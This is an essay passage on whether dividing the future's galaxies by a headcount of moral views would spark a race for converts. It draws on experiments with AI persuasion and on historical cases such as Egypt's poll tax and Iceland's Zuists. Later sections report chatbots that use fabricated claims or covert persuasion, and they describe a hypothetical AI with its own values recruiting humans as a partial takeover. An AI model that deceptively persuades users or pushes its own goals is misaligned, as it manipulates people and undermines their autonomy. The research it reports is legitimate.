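In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. Today, people usually use "Goodhart's law" more broadly, to mean that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For instance, a school that loses funding over poor test scores may teach pupils to pass tests instead of teaching them the subject.

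A census of moral views would have the same problem. Hardly anyone today has a reason to lie to a census taker about being a conservationist, so the answers are a reasonable guide to what people value. They would be a much less reliable guide if each answer added 2.5 galaxies to a view's share of the future, because more people would have a reason to lie.

Suppose 100 people are evenly divided between worship and hedonism, and the worshippers bribe or threaten 20 hedonists into registering as worshippers. The count is now 70 to 30, although nobody's values have changed, and the worshippers receive 40% more than an honest count would have given them. If the hedonists had also done this to 20 worshippers, the count would still be 50 to 50. Forty people would be registered under a view they didn't hold, but each group would receive the correct share. The misallocation is therefore largest when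 one group is much less scrupulous than the other, and it favours the less scrupulous group.

This weakens the case for the rule. Counting heads gives a shepherd and a bank director an equal say only if the count reflects what each of them thinks. If the director pays the shepherd's rent in return for his registration, the director gets the shepherd's say too. The deceived dentist poses a subtler problem, which a better census would not be enough to solve. She isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector would record her as a worshipper.

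### Views that are good at spreading

Even without fraud, a race for converts can favour views for reasons unrelated to their merits. Suppose worshippers and hedonists start out equal in number, and the ratio of worshippers to hedonists rises by 3% a year because worshippers recruit more keenly. Worshippers will be 81% of the total after 50 years and 95% after a century, whether or not worship is a good use of the universe.

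A view may spread because it is easy to explain or flattering to believe, because it promises rewards to those who join, or because it teaches its adherents to shun anyone who leaves. A view that asks people to doubt themselves and to let their neighbours make up their own minds is at a disadvantage. Groups would also have reason to change their views to attract converts. The worshippers, for example, might win over most of humanity by announcing that a minute of prayer a year is enough, but their view would then have little in common with the one they started with.

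Pushy recruiting can backfire. Baumann suggests that the Westboro Baptist Church, known for its campaign against gay people, may have created more activists on the other side. People also think about the views they adopt, and if they reason well, better arguments will spread further. This is the main reason to hope that views that spread well will also tend to be good.

This hope is stronger for factual beliefs than for values. Someone who is wrong about which mushrooms are safe may soon find out by getting sick. Tomasik argued in his original essay that everyone has to adapt to the same real world, but no similar pressure pushes people towards the values he cares about. Which views spread best also depends on technology. A view that did well when people heard long sermons may do badly when they watch short videos, and the view that replaces it need not be wiser. Once a view has won, its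 adherents don't want to reverse the change, because they judge it an improvement by their new standards.

### Does competition keep people thinking well?

Christiano returned to these questions in a 2021 online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money. Christiano worried that competition pushes people towards whichever ideologies spread best, and he wanted to separate competition from deliberation, the process by which people work out what they want. But doing without competition also frightened him a little, because groups with bad enough habits of thought now tend to lose out to others. Without that pressure, everyone else might only be able to wait for those groups to correct themselves.

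Dai was more worried, suggesting that perhaps very few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. In Dai's account, today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because Europeans conquered other societies, or because those societies adopted the standards to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how much competition matters, which could range from weeding out a few people who go wrong to being the only thing that makes progress possible.

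Dai and Christiano also gave rough estimates. Dai thought we would probably lose well over half of the future's potential value to bad deliberation, for example because people fall for bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that we would lose about 10% to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about the hard ones. On his figures, competition might save about 5% of the future's value, the equivalent of a billion galaxies.

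Neither estimate rests on much data. Dai admitted having no direct evidence that societies can decline permanently, and pointed instead to recent experience. In local policy debates, people had begun to judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to Dai had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and one of them, whom Dai had trusted with a lot of money, feared that a COVID vaccine would kill Dai. As a mechanism, Dai proposed that people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are, much as they wear clothes, so standards of reasoning could drift as fashions do, with nothing to pull them back.

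Christiano's lower figure rests mainly on the lack of evidence for lasting decline. Many of the bad cases he could think of involved violence or insecure property, and he pictured a future in which everyone is safe and well off. He attributed most of the easy losses to people gaining the power to make a mistaken view permanent, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Dai's anecdotes show that intelligent people can go badly wrong, but not that they or their descendants will stay wrong for millions of years. But a headcount rule with permanent shares would be the sort of commitment that worried Christiano, since people who gave up a bad idea after the count might find that its share of the galaxies was already gone.

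Even if Dai is right about the past, a conversion race might not keep people thinking well. In the competition Dai describes, societies suffered for being wrong about cannon or crops. But a group in a conversion race only has to be convincing, so one with a foolish view would do very well if its videos were persuasive enough. Christiano thought some kinds of competition were much better than others, and said he would far rather see states compete to be good places to live than fight wars. Rival views could compete in a similar way if outsiders could visit their communities, talk to people who had left, and take a few years to decide whether they wanted to live like that.

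## How well can AI systems change what people believe?

A conversion race does most harm when groups can change minds cheaply, in large numbers and without good arguments. Since 2024, experiments with more than a hundred thousand people have tested how well AI systems change minds. Nearly all of them measured opinions about policies, politicians or conspiracy theories. Nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot can convert a believer from one religion to another.

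### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with the best human persuaders they could recruit. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

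The strongest human team was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still won by 4.1 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

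The AI systems won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human missionaries may therefore compete better in person, where an AI can't win by typing more. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and a trusted friend might do better.

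In the fourth experiment, persuaders asked participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, but the AI's advantage evidently extends to what people do as well as what they say.

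People also seem to argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought its opinions were fixed and saw no point in trying to change them.

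Warnings can make AI less persuasive, depending on their content. Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to reduce its effect, according to earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson also gives some protection.

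### False claims work about as well as true ones

One reason to tolerate a race for converts was the hope that better arguments would spread further. The experiments only partly support that hope.

Hackenburg also led the largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political positions with 19 AI models. One model, GPT-4o, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with factual claims. The researchers checked nearly half a million of the chatbots' claims and found that the more information a chatbot supplied, the less accurate it tended to be, as LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* explains.

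In the contest with the debaters, the total number of claims a persuader made was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were wrong.

Lin and colleagues studied elections in a 2025 *Nature* paper. In the American part, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada and Poland the average shift was about 10 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* These chatbots also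 relied on factual claims, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that some were fabricated.

Earlier work on conspiracy theories was more encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a chatbot responded to each participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Participants' belief had fallen after about eight minutes and was still lower two months later.

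Some of the same researchers have since tested whether AI can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People reported more trust in AI after a model had argued for the conspiracy. But large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against it, and later corrections could undo the false beliefs. Instructing the models to give only accurate information also made them far worse at promoting conspiracies.

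Such an instruction would stop the worshippers' chatbot from inventing a miracle, but it would do much less about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether prayer or pleasure is the better use of a galaxy.

### Most of the effect wears off

A month after the first experiment in the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants the same policy questions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

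Even if most of the persuasion fades within a year, it could still win a group a larger share if the count fixes shares permanently. Converts would need to hold the view only on the day of the count, so the group could concentrate its efforts on the week before. It might also keep people persuaded by talking to them repeatedly, though nobody has yet tested this over many months.

One small experiment suggests that chatbots may be able to change people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the participant had been strict and for strictness if they had been lenient. Lenient ratings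 rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later the effect was, if anything, slightly larger, with averages of 4.7 and 7.0.

The finding is less secure than the paper's title suggests. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, this tendency could explain the shift. Ratings in the control condition stayed stable, but they started near the middle, where little drift would be expected. Teng and colleagues report that further checks excluded this explanation, but a test in a larger group would be useful. Becoming half a point more tolerant of nepotism is also a much smaller change than adopting a new morality.

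### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested covert persuasion by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21.

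The covert chatbot may have done so badly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Someone who regularly asks one about God, guilt or how to live would give it many more chances to persuade them. Even so, the result suggests that an AI that can win a debate may not be able to quietly convert its users.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside experiments and found hardly any. In the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its text-message chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, a church that contacted a million people would get 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Even if half of these ended in conversion, the church would gain less than 0.2% of the people it contacted.

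Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections but did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence than the lack of replies, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and many other things affect elections. The lack of replies matters because a group can't use a chatbot to persuade people who ignore it.

### From opinions to conversions

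Changing religion can mean losing friends, upsetting parents and giving up a weekly routine, while changing an opinion on a policy rarely has such consequences. Chatbots also seem to have less effect where people's views are firmer. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by about 4 points, while chatbots in a smaller American experiment moved opinions on legalising psychedelics by 10 to 14 points. And changing what people think doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. In the experiments for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI changed behaviour, but its effects on attitudes didn't predict its effects on actions.

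However, about 35% of American adults have left the religion they grew up in, according to survey figures that Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) cite in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. Most presumably did so over years and for reasons that didn't come from a chatbot, but a patient AI companion could be present throughout such a change.

A headcount rule may also require much less than a religious conversion. An accountant who has never thought about distant galaxies could switch from "conservationist" to "hedonist" on the form without changing her friends, her habits or her church. For people like her, the choice is much more like the policy questions in the experiments than a question of faith. There may be billions of such people, and AI could probably persuade a sizeable fraction of them to switch, at least for a few weeks, if it could get them to talk to it. There is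 no comparable evidence that it could convert devout Muslims to hedonism or committed atheists to Catholicism.

Religious groups have started to use chatbots. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria in the 1950s, has one called "Apostle Stephen". When a writer asked it about congregations in Coventry, it required a name, email address and phone number, according to Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026). There seem to be no published figures on how many people such chatbots convert. They might even put people off. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which exposure to robot preachers weakened religious commitment.

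### Cheaper converts and unequal tools

AI could most obviously change a conversion race by lowering the cost of each convert. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, but these figures include the cost of reaching voters, which probably explains why the saving is fairly modest. Newer models may have lowered the cost further, since they persuade better.

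If every group got the same saving, the contest model predicts no change in their spending or shares, because each would buy more persuasion with the same money. If only one group had the cheaper method, it would win 57% to 68% of the pool at these prices.

Some sects could well have access to more persuasive AI than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies with 19,145 people, and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In the Science study, training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. A sect that could pay for such training, or whose members included the head of an AI company, would have an advantage that its rivals might not be able to buy.

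Cheap persuasion might instead help small groups that could never afford missionaries. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible, but they point out that AI companies could gain influence even if everyone had access to the same models, because the companies decide what their models will argue for. Some models already refuse to argue for certain positions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and its GPT-5.6-terra declined to argue for a flat tax in five of ten trial runs for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A religion that the leading models declined to promote would have to rely on people or other models.

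Models don't treat religions evenly even when nobody has told them to persuade. Israelsen and colleagues gave 20 models messages from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The messages covered all 182 possible moves among 14 religions and outlooks, including atheism. On average, the models were more encouraging about joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than about leaving them. The reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. No model openly urged anyone to convert, and the researchers didn't test whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

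In other settings, models may favour secular views by leaving religion out. A researcher quoted in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) said that AI systems encourage people to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with pastors, rabbis or imams.

### Believers who ask to stay faithful

AI could also make people harder to convert. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter asked what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful, partly to show their devotion. Such an assistant might answer its owner's doubts, hide messages from rival missionaries, or point out attempts at persuasion.

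Another participant expected this to affect only a small share of the future, because it would take an odd combination of religious orthodoxy and strategic thinking about superintelligence, and the believers would have to refuse to change at all over an immense time. The first commenter replied that nobody would need a strategy, because among billions of believers, somebody would try it as soon as AI assistants were good enough. Others would follow through imitation and competition, much as the threat of hell for non-believers had spread.

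Under a headcount rule, the first commenter's worry seems the more realistic one. The believers would have to stay the same only until the count, not for a billion years, and their group would have a strong reason to encourage them to do so.

Suppose that, in the example with 100 people, 20 of the 40 who are open to persuasion lean towards worship and ask their assistants to keep them there. Only 20 people are left to compete for, so each group spends 5 units instead of 10 and wins 10 of those people. The worshippers finish with 60% and the hedonists with 40%.

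The hedonists would therefore want the other 20 people to bind themselves too. If they all did, each group would have half of the shares, and neither would spend anything on the race because nobody would be left to persuade. But 40 people would have committed to whichever view they happened to lean towards before hearing the other side. Groups would also have reason to reach people ever earlier, and the easiest people to bind might be children whose parents chose their assistants for them.

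Nobody has yet tested how well an assistant could do this. The experiments with warnings suggest that it might help simply by pointing out attempts at persuasion. Ordinary assistants may have the opposite effect. Most of the models that Israelsen and colleagues tested tended to encourage whatever change of religion the user proposed, though Anthropic's tended to discourage it. Waleed Kadous, who developed a chatbot for Muslims called Ansari, worries that models flatter the user and neglect the user's community. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* reports that believers might then drift towards "more individualised" practice.

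### AI systems with values of their own

An AI system might also recruit for itself. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace imagines a system with unusual values that isn't capable of taking over the world. Grace thinks many such systems would do better to promote their values straight away than to hide their aims until they were powerful enough to win, as theories often assume they would. They could write essays and make videos or, if they talk to billions of people every day, subtly take those values for granted. In a deliberately silly example, an AI that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X designs a catchy flag with stripes on it.

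Grace argues from the premise that influence over the future comes in degrees, so an AI that took over 1% of the world might get something like 1% of the future in expectation. Under a headcount rule, the proportion would be exact. An AI that persuaded 1% of humanity to share its goals would redirect 200 million galaxies, even if the census didn't count AI systems.

There is little sign that today's models spread their own leanings by accident. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models told to argue for a side with models that gave information in their usual way. The models told to argue clearly moved people's answers, but the others had no detectable effect. A system trying to spread its values might do better, though the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment was also trying and moved opinion by only 1 point.

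A one-point shift in belief could still matter if it reached enough people. About 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, by an estimate that Teng and colleagues cite. If 1% of them changed their view, that would be nine million people, whose shares would total 22.5 million galaxies. Rival systems with different values might cancel out each other's influence, but only if the market were more evenly divided than it is now. GPT models account for about 77% of it, according to the figures that Israelsen and colleagues use.

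Grace points out that an AI recruiting this way would be much easier to notice than one lying in wait, but that the attempts could begin long before any system could seize power. She isn't sure the attempts would always be bad, since people might come to enjoy the stripes. Her example is reassuring partly because a modest number of stripes would satisfy the AI. If its view were linear, it would want stripes in every galaxy and have as much reason as any human missionary to keep looking for converts.

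## What happened when money or power depended on religious affiliation?

Governments have often attached money or power to religious affiliation. Egyptian Christians could escape a tax by converting to Islam. Churches in Iceland and Italy receive public money according to how many people choose them. In the sixteenth century, a German prince could change the official religion of everyone he ruled.

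A person recorded under a new religion may have converted sincerely. They may also have declared the new religion to get a reward, without changing their beliefs, or conformed because they would have lost their home or their life if they refused. Historians can seldom tell from official records which of these happened, so they have to infer it from who converted, when, and whether they stayed in the new religion.

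### Egypt's poll tax

When Arab armies conquered Egypt in 641, nearly everyone there was Christian, and most were Copts, members of the Egyptian church. The new rulers imposed a yearly poll tax on every free adult man who wasn't a Muslim. A man who converted no longer had to pay it. From about 750 the official rate was one dinar for the poor, two for people in the middle and four for the rich. Over the next two centuries the tax came to about 8% of a year's wages in the lowest bracket and 10% in the middle one, but was negligible for the rich.

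If Copts converted to save money, the poorer ones should have converted most, and conversion should have been most common where officials collected the most tax. The economic historian Mohamed Saleh tested both predictions in 2018. He used 408 tax payments recorded on papyri between 641 and 1100, lists of churches and monasteries from around 1200 and 1500, and samples from the Egyptian censuses of 1848 and 1868.

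Villages in high-tax districts were 15 percentage points less likely than others to have a church or monastery in 1200, and 38 points less likely in 1500. In the census samples, about half of the Coptic working men from rural districts were artisans, merchants or white-collar workers, compared with a fifth of the Muslims. Few people had moved into or out of Egypt, so most of those Muslims were descendants of Copts who had converted. The gap between Copts and Muslims in white-collar work was also wider where the tax had been high. One would expect this if the tax had led poorer families to convert while richer ones stayed Christian.

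The evidence is seriously limited because tax papyri survive from only four of Egypt's 42 districts. Historians also disagree about when and why most Copts converted. Some emphasise the crushing of Coptic tax revolts, later persecution, or the appeal of Islam itself. Saleh doesn't claim that the tax was the only cause, but the other explanations don't easily explain why poor Copts converted more than rich ones. Bosnia may have had a similar pattern. *Peasants into Muslims*, which uses Ottoman tax registers from 1468 and 1604, reports that poorer villages were more likely to convert to Islam, though it offers the poll tax as an explanation only as a hypothesis.

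Poor converts were not necessarily insincere. A Copt who was already drawn to Islam might have needed only a small push, while another might have cared little about either religion. The tax had less effect where people were strongly attached to the old faith. In *Taxing Identity*, Saleh and Tirole (2021) found that villages were more likely to have kept their churches if, according to Coptic legend, the Holy Family had visited them on its flight into Egypt.

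### How much would a ruler give up for a convert?

Each conversion cost the treasury a taxpayer, so rulers had to choose between money and converts. Saleh and Tirole model the choice by assuming that each Copt would pay up to some maximum amount to remain Christian, and would convert if the tax rose above it. If F(t) is the fraction who convert when the tax is t, the revenue per original Copt is

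t × (1 − F(t))

Suppose these maximum amounts are spread evenly between zero and four dinars. A tax of one dinar then converts a quarter of the Copts and raises 0.75 dinars per original Copt. A tax of two dinars converts half of them and raises 1 dinar. A tax of three dinars converts three quarters of them, and revenue falls back to 0.75 dinars. A ruler who wanted only money would therefore charge two dinars.

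A ruler who also wanted converts would go further. If he disliked each remaining Christian as much as losing c dinars, he would choose the tax that maximises

(t − c) × (1 − F(t))

When c is one dinar, the best tax is 2.5 dinars. At that rate, 62.5% of the Copts convert and the tax raises about 0.94 dinars per original Copt. The ruler gives up about 0.06 dinars in revenue per original Copt to convert another eighth of them, or half a dinar per extra convert.

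To find out which kind of ruler Egypt had, Saleh and Tirole compared districts where Arab tribes had settled, and where Arabs were therefore more likely to run the tax office, with districts where Copts probably still ran it. Around 1200, 14% of villages in the Arab-settled districts had a church or monastery, compared with 22% elsewhere. Recorded poll-tax payments averaged 1.36 dinars in the Arab-settled districts and 1.07 elsewhere, but estimated revenue per person in the Arab-settled districts was only about half that elsewhere. Arab officials therefore seem to have taxed Copts at a higher rate than the one that would have raised the most money. But the payment and revenue figures come from the same four districts as before, only one of which had no Arab settlers.

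Their other test covers 65 caliphs between 641 and 1170. They classed a caliph as pious if Muslim chroniclers didn't describe him as a drinker, a measure that is crude but unrelated to how he treated Christians. They then searched Coptic chronicles for tax rises and waves of conversion. Pious caliphs were 29% more likely to raise the tax and 26% more likely to reign during a wave of conversions. One of the most pious, Umar II, saw poll-tax revenue falling and still called for more conversions, arguing that God had not sent Muhammad to collect taxes.

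Some rulers were willing to pay for converts even though nobody had promised them a share of anything in return. They may have wanted to spread their faith, or to have more subjects who would support them. Dividing shares of the future by number of adherents would give groups another reason to pay for converts.

Converts to Islam also later lost part of their tax advantage. At first, Muslim landholders paid a lower land tax than Christians, limited to a tenth of the harvest. Around 750 the caliphs raised it to the Christian rate. By then converts could not safely return to Christianity, because the penalty for leaving Islam was death. Saleh and Tirole suggest that the rulers waited until enough Copts had converted because converts had less reason to rebel than people who were still paying to keep their religion. A sect that promised its converts private galaxies might likewise take back part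 of the reward after adherents were counted, unless the converts could enforce the promise.

### Iceland's instant Sumerians

According to the Government of Iceland, the state collects a fixed sum through the tax system for each person aged 16 or over and passes it to the religious society that the person belongs to. For 2016 the sum was about 10,375 krona, or $80.

In 2013 a Zuist society, devoted to the gods of ancient Sumer, registered in Iceland with four members, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Zuism Timeline*. Two years later it was about to lose its registration for inactivity when activists took it over and promised to refund the fee to anyone who joined. More than 3,000 people joined within two weeks, according to Euro Weekly News' *Icelandic religion pays citizens their tax back* (2015). Statistics Iceland's *Religious and life stance affiliation 1 January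 2015* puts the population at 329,100, so almost 1% of the country had become Zuists. Zuists also outnumbered the members of the country's Muslim association, according to Fortune (2015).

Hardly any of the new members seem to have believed in the Sumerian gods. One politician complained that people had joined for the money or as a protest, and none to practise the religion. The Zuists more or less agreed. They wrote on their website that their main aim was to end the legal privileges of religious organisations, and they also wanted the state to stop registering people's religion. Many of the new members may have sincerely held that view, but the register had no category for it, so the state listed them as followers of a Sumerian religion.

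Iceland had a check on sham religions. The US State Department's *2015 Report on International Religious Freedom* describes a four-person panel, including one member nominated by the university's theology and religious studies department, that reviewed each group's application and required the group to practise "a creed or religion". But the panel vetted the groups and not their members. Officials running a census of moral views could make the same mistake if they confirmed that worship was a genuine view but did not check whether the people registering for it actually worshipped.

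The Zuist activists didn't need their own money to recruit people, because the state would fund the refunds they promised. Similarly, a sect could promise converts galaxies it hadn't yet received. No rival was bidding against the activists, but they promised members the full fee because they cared more about the protest than the money. It is unclear how much they paid back. Iceland Monitor's *Icelanders flocking to the Zuist religion* (2015) reported that the tax authorities had announced they would tax any refunds as income.

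It is just as striking that about 99% of Icelanders didn't join, even though anyone over 16 could do so just by filling in a form. Some people presumably hadn't heard of the offer, some doubted they would get the money, and some wouldn't leave their church for $80. The payment persuaded a small minority to join very quickly, but we can infer little from that about how many would have joined for $800.

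Iceland also suggests that paying religious groups per member doesn't always lead them to compete for members. The national church loses income with every member who leaves, yet its share of the population fell from 93% in 1990 to 56% in 2026. Either the church didn't try very hard to keep people or their reasons for leaving were stronger than anything it could offer.

### Signing for a church in Italy

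Italy has come closer to a headcount rule. Since a law of 1985, the state has set aside eight thousandths of its income-tax revenue, and taxpayers can sign for the Catholic Church, the state itself or one of several smaller religious bodies to receive it. More than half of them usually sign for nobody. The state still distributes their part of the money, in proportion to the signatures of everyone else:

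share of body i = signatures for i / all signatures

A signature counts the same whether the taxpayer is rich or poor. Suppose 100 taxpayers produce a fund of €1,000 and 40 of them sign, 28 for the Catholic Church, eight for the state and four for the Waldensians, a small Protestant church. The state then receives €200, the Waldensians €100 and the Catholic Church €700, which is 70% of the money with the support of 28% of the taxpayers.

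Each signature in this example is worth €25, although the average taxpayer contributed only €10. If the Catholic Church persuades one of the state's supporters to switch, it gains the full €25. If it persuades someone who would not otherwise sign, it gains only about €7, because most of that person's money was already going to it. The Waldensians would gain about €22 from the same person. A small church therefore has more reason than a dominant one to persuade non-signers to sign, and the dominant church does quite well even if they don't.

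Italy's Catholic bishops advertise on television during tax season. Their advertisements mostly show soup kitchens, shelters and missions to poor countries, though the Church spends more of the money on clergy and worship than on charity. Italy's Court of Auditors has criticised the state for doing far less to promote its own option. In the contest model, the side that spends nothing loses the whole pool. The Italian state has kept a sizeable share with little effort, so some taxpayers evidently decide without the help of advertising.

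An Italian who signs for a church on a tax return doesn't have to claim to believe in it. The Waldensians receive many times more signatures than they have members, partly because they attract non-believers by promising to spend the money on welfare and culture instead of worship. A headcount rule could copy this by asking people how they want their share used, without asking what they believe. Rival groups would then have a reason to offer attractive plans for their galaxies, but also to publicize the charitable parts and leave out the rest.

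### When one convert brought a whole territory

In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg ended a war in the Holy Roman Empire by letting most of its princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. Lawyers later summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio*, meaning that whoever rules the land decides its religion. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. This was generous for the time, but little comfort to farmers who knew only their own land.

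The rule made a prince's conversion matter more than any number of conversions among his subjects, because only his could change the territory's official religion. The Catholic side saw the danger in 1555 and insisted on an exception that required prince-bishops to give up their office and lands if they left the Catholic Church.

The exception soon led to fighting. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne, Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, turned Protestant and tried to marry and keep his territory. He was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Catholic forces drove him out in a war that lasted until 1588.

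The rule mostly produced conformity among ordinary people. The Electorate of the Palatinate became officially Lutheran in 1556, Calvinist in the 1560s, Lutheran again after 1576 and Calvinist again after 1583, as one ruler followed another. Each new regime replaced pastors and changed the services. Most villagers probably did not sincerely change their theology four times in under thirty years. Sometimes subjects refused to follow their ruler. When the elector of Brandenburg became a Calvinist in 1613, his Lutheran subjects resisted and he let them remain Lutheran. The Peace of Westphalia later weakened the princes' power over religion by tying each territory's worship largely to what it had been in 1624.

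A headcount rule gives a prince only one person's share. But if a government could dictate what its citizens wrote on the form, religious groups would again have a strong incentive to win over rulers, as they did in 1555. A dictator who made 100 million people register as worshippers would bring the worshippers 250 million galaxies, so they would have far more reason to court the dictator than to preach to anyone else there.

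### How long did the converts stay?

The number of Zuists in Iceland fell from a peak of about 3,100 to 1,213 in 2020 and 391 in 2025, and official figures showed none by 2026. This is roughly what one would expect of people who had joined to get a refund or to protest.

In Egypt, the law punished leaving Islam with death and made the children of a Muslim father Muslims from birth, so a man who converted to save a dinar a year also decided the religion of his descendants. *Coptic culture and conversion in medieval Cairo, 1293–1524 A.D* follows one convert family through six generations as it assimilated into Muslim society. Muslim writers of the period suspected such converts of insincerity, just as Spanish Christians later suspected converted Jews and Muslims and passed statutes against them. Even where the Egyptian converts were insincere, their grandchildren would often have been sincere,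 since they had grown up as Muslims and had no other religion to return to.

The time between the conversion and the count therefore matters a great deal. A census taken a month after a bribe would record many insincere converts, while one taken a century later might find a large community of sincere believers that existed only because of the bribe. If shares were permanent, a group could keep the share it gained through bribery even if its converts later drifted away, as Iceland's Zuists did.

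These cases are an imperfect guide to a contest for the universe. Icelanders can change their registration whenever they like and Italians can sign differently next year, so a church that loses support can try to win it back. Even Egypt's rulers were competing over only one country's taxes and loyalties. Groups competing for a permanent share of everything would have reason to spend much more and to be less scrupulous.

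The people they were trying to recruit might not care so much. The Icelanders who signed up expected to have $80 to spend within months, whereas a galaxy would be of no use to anyone for a very long time. A group that wanted nominal converts might therefore do better offering them cash than galaxies. If 1% of humanity would change their registration for $80, as almost 1% of Icelanders did, the group could buy 80 million declarations for $6.4 billion, or $32 per galaxy.

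## Would fixing the count at one date stop the race?

One response to a conversion race is to set a count date and base the shares on the numbers of adherents on that date. Nobody would pay $80 for a declaration that came too late to count. Officials could choose a date that has already passed, announce one in advance, or keep the date secret until it has passed.

Whichever they choose, the count ends the race only if each person's share stays with the view they held on the count date, presumably in the hands of trustees. If a hedonist with a share of 2.5 galaxies later became a worshipper, those galaxies would still go to pleasure. If people could instead use their galaxies as they liked, missionaries could keep persuading them after the count, until the last galaxy was in use.

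### A date in the past

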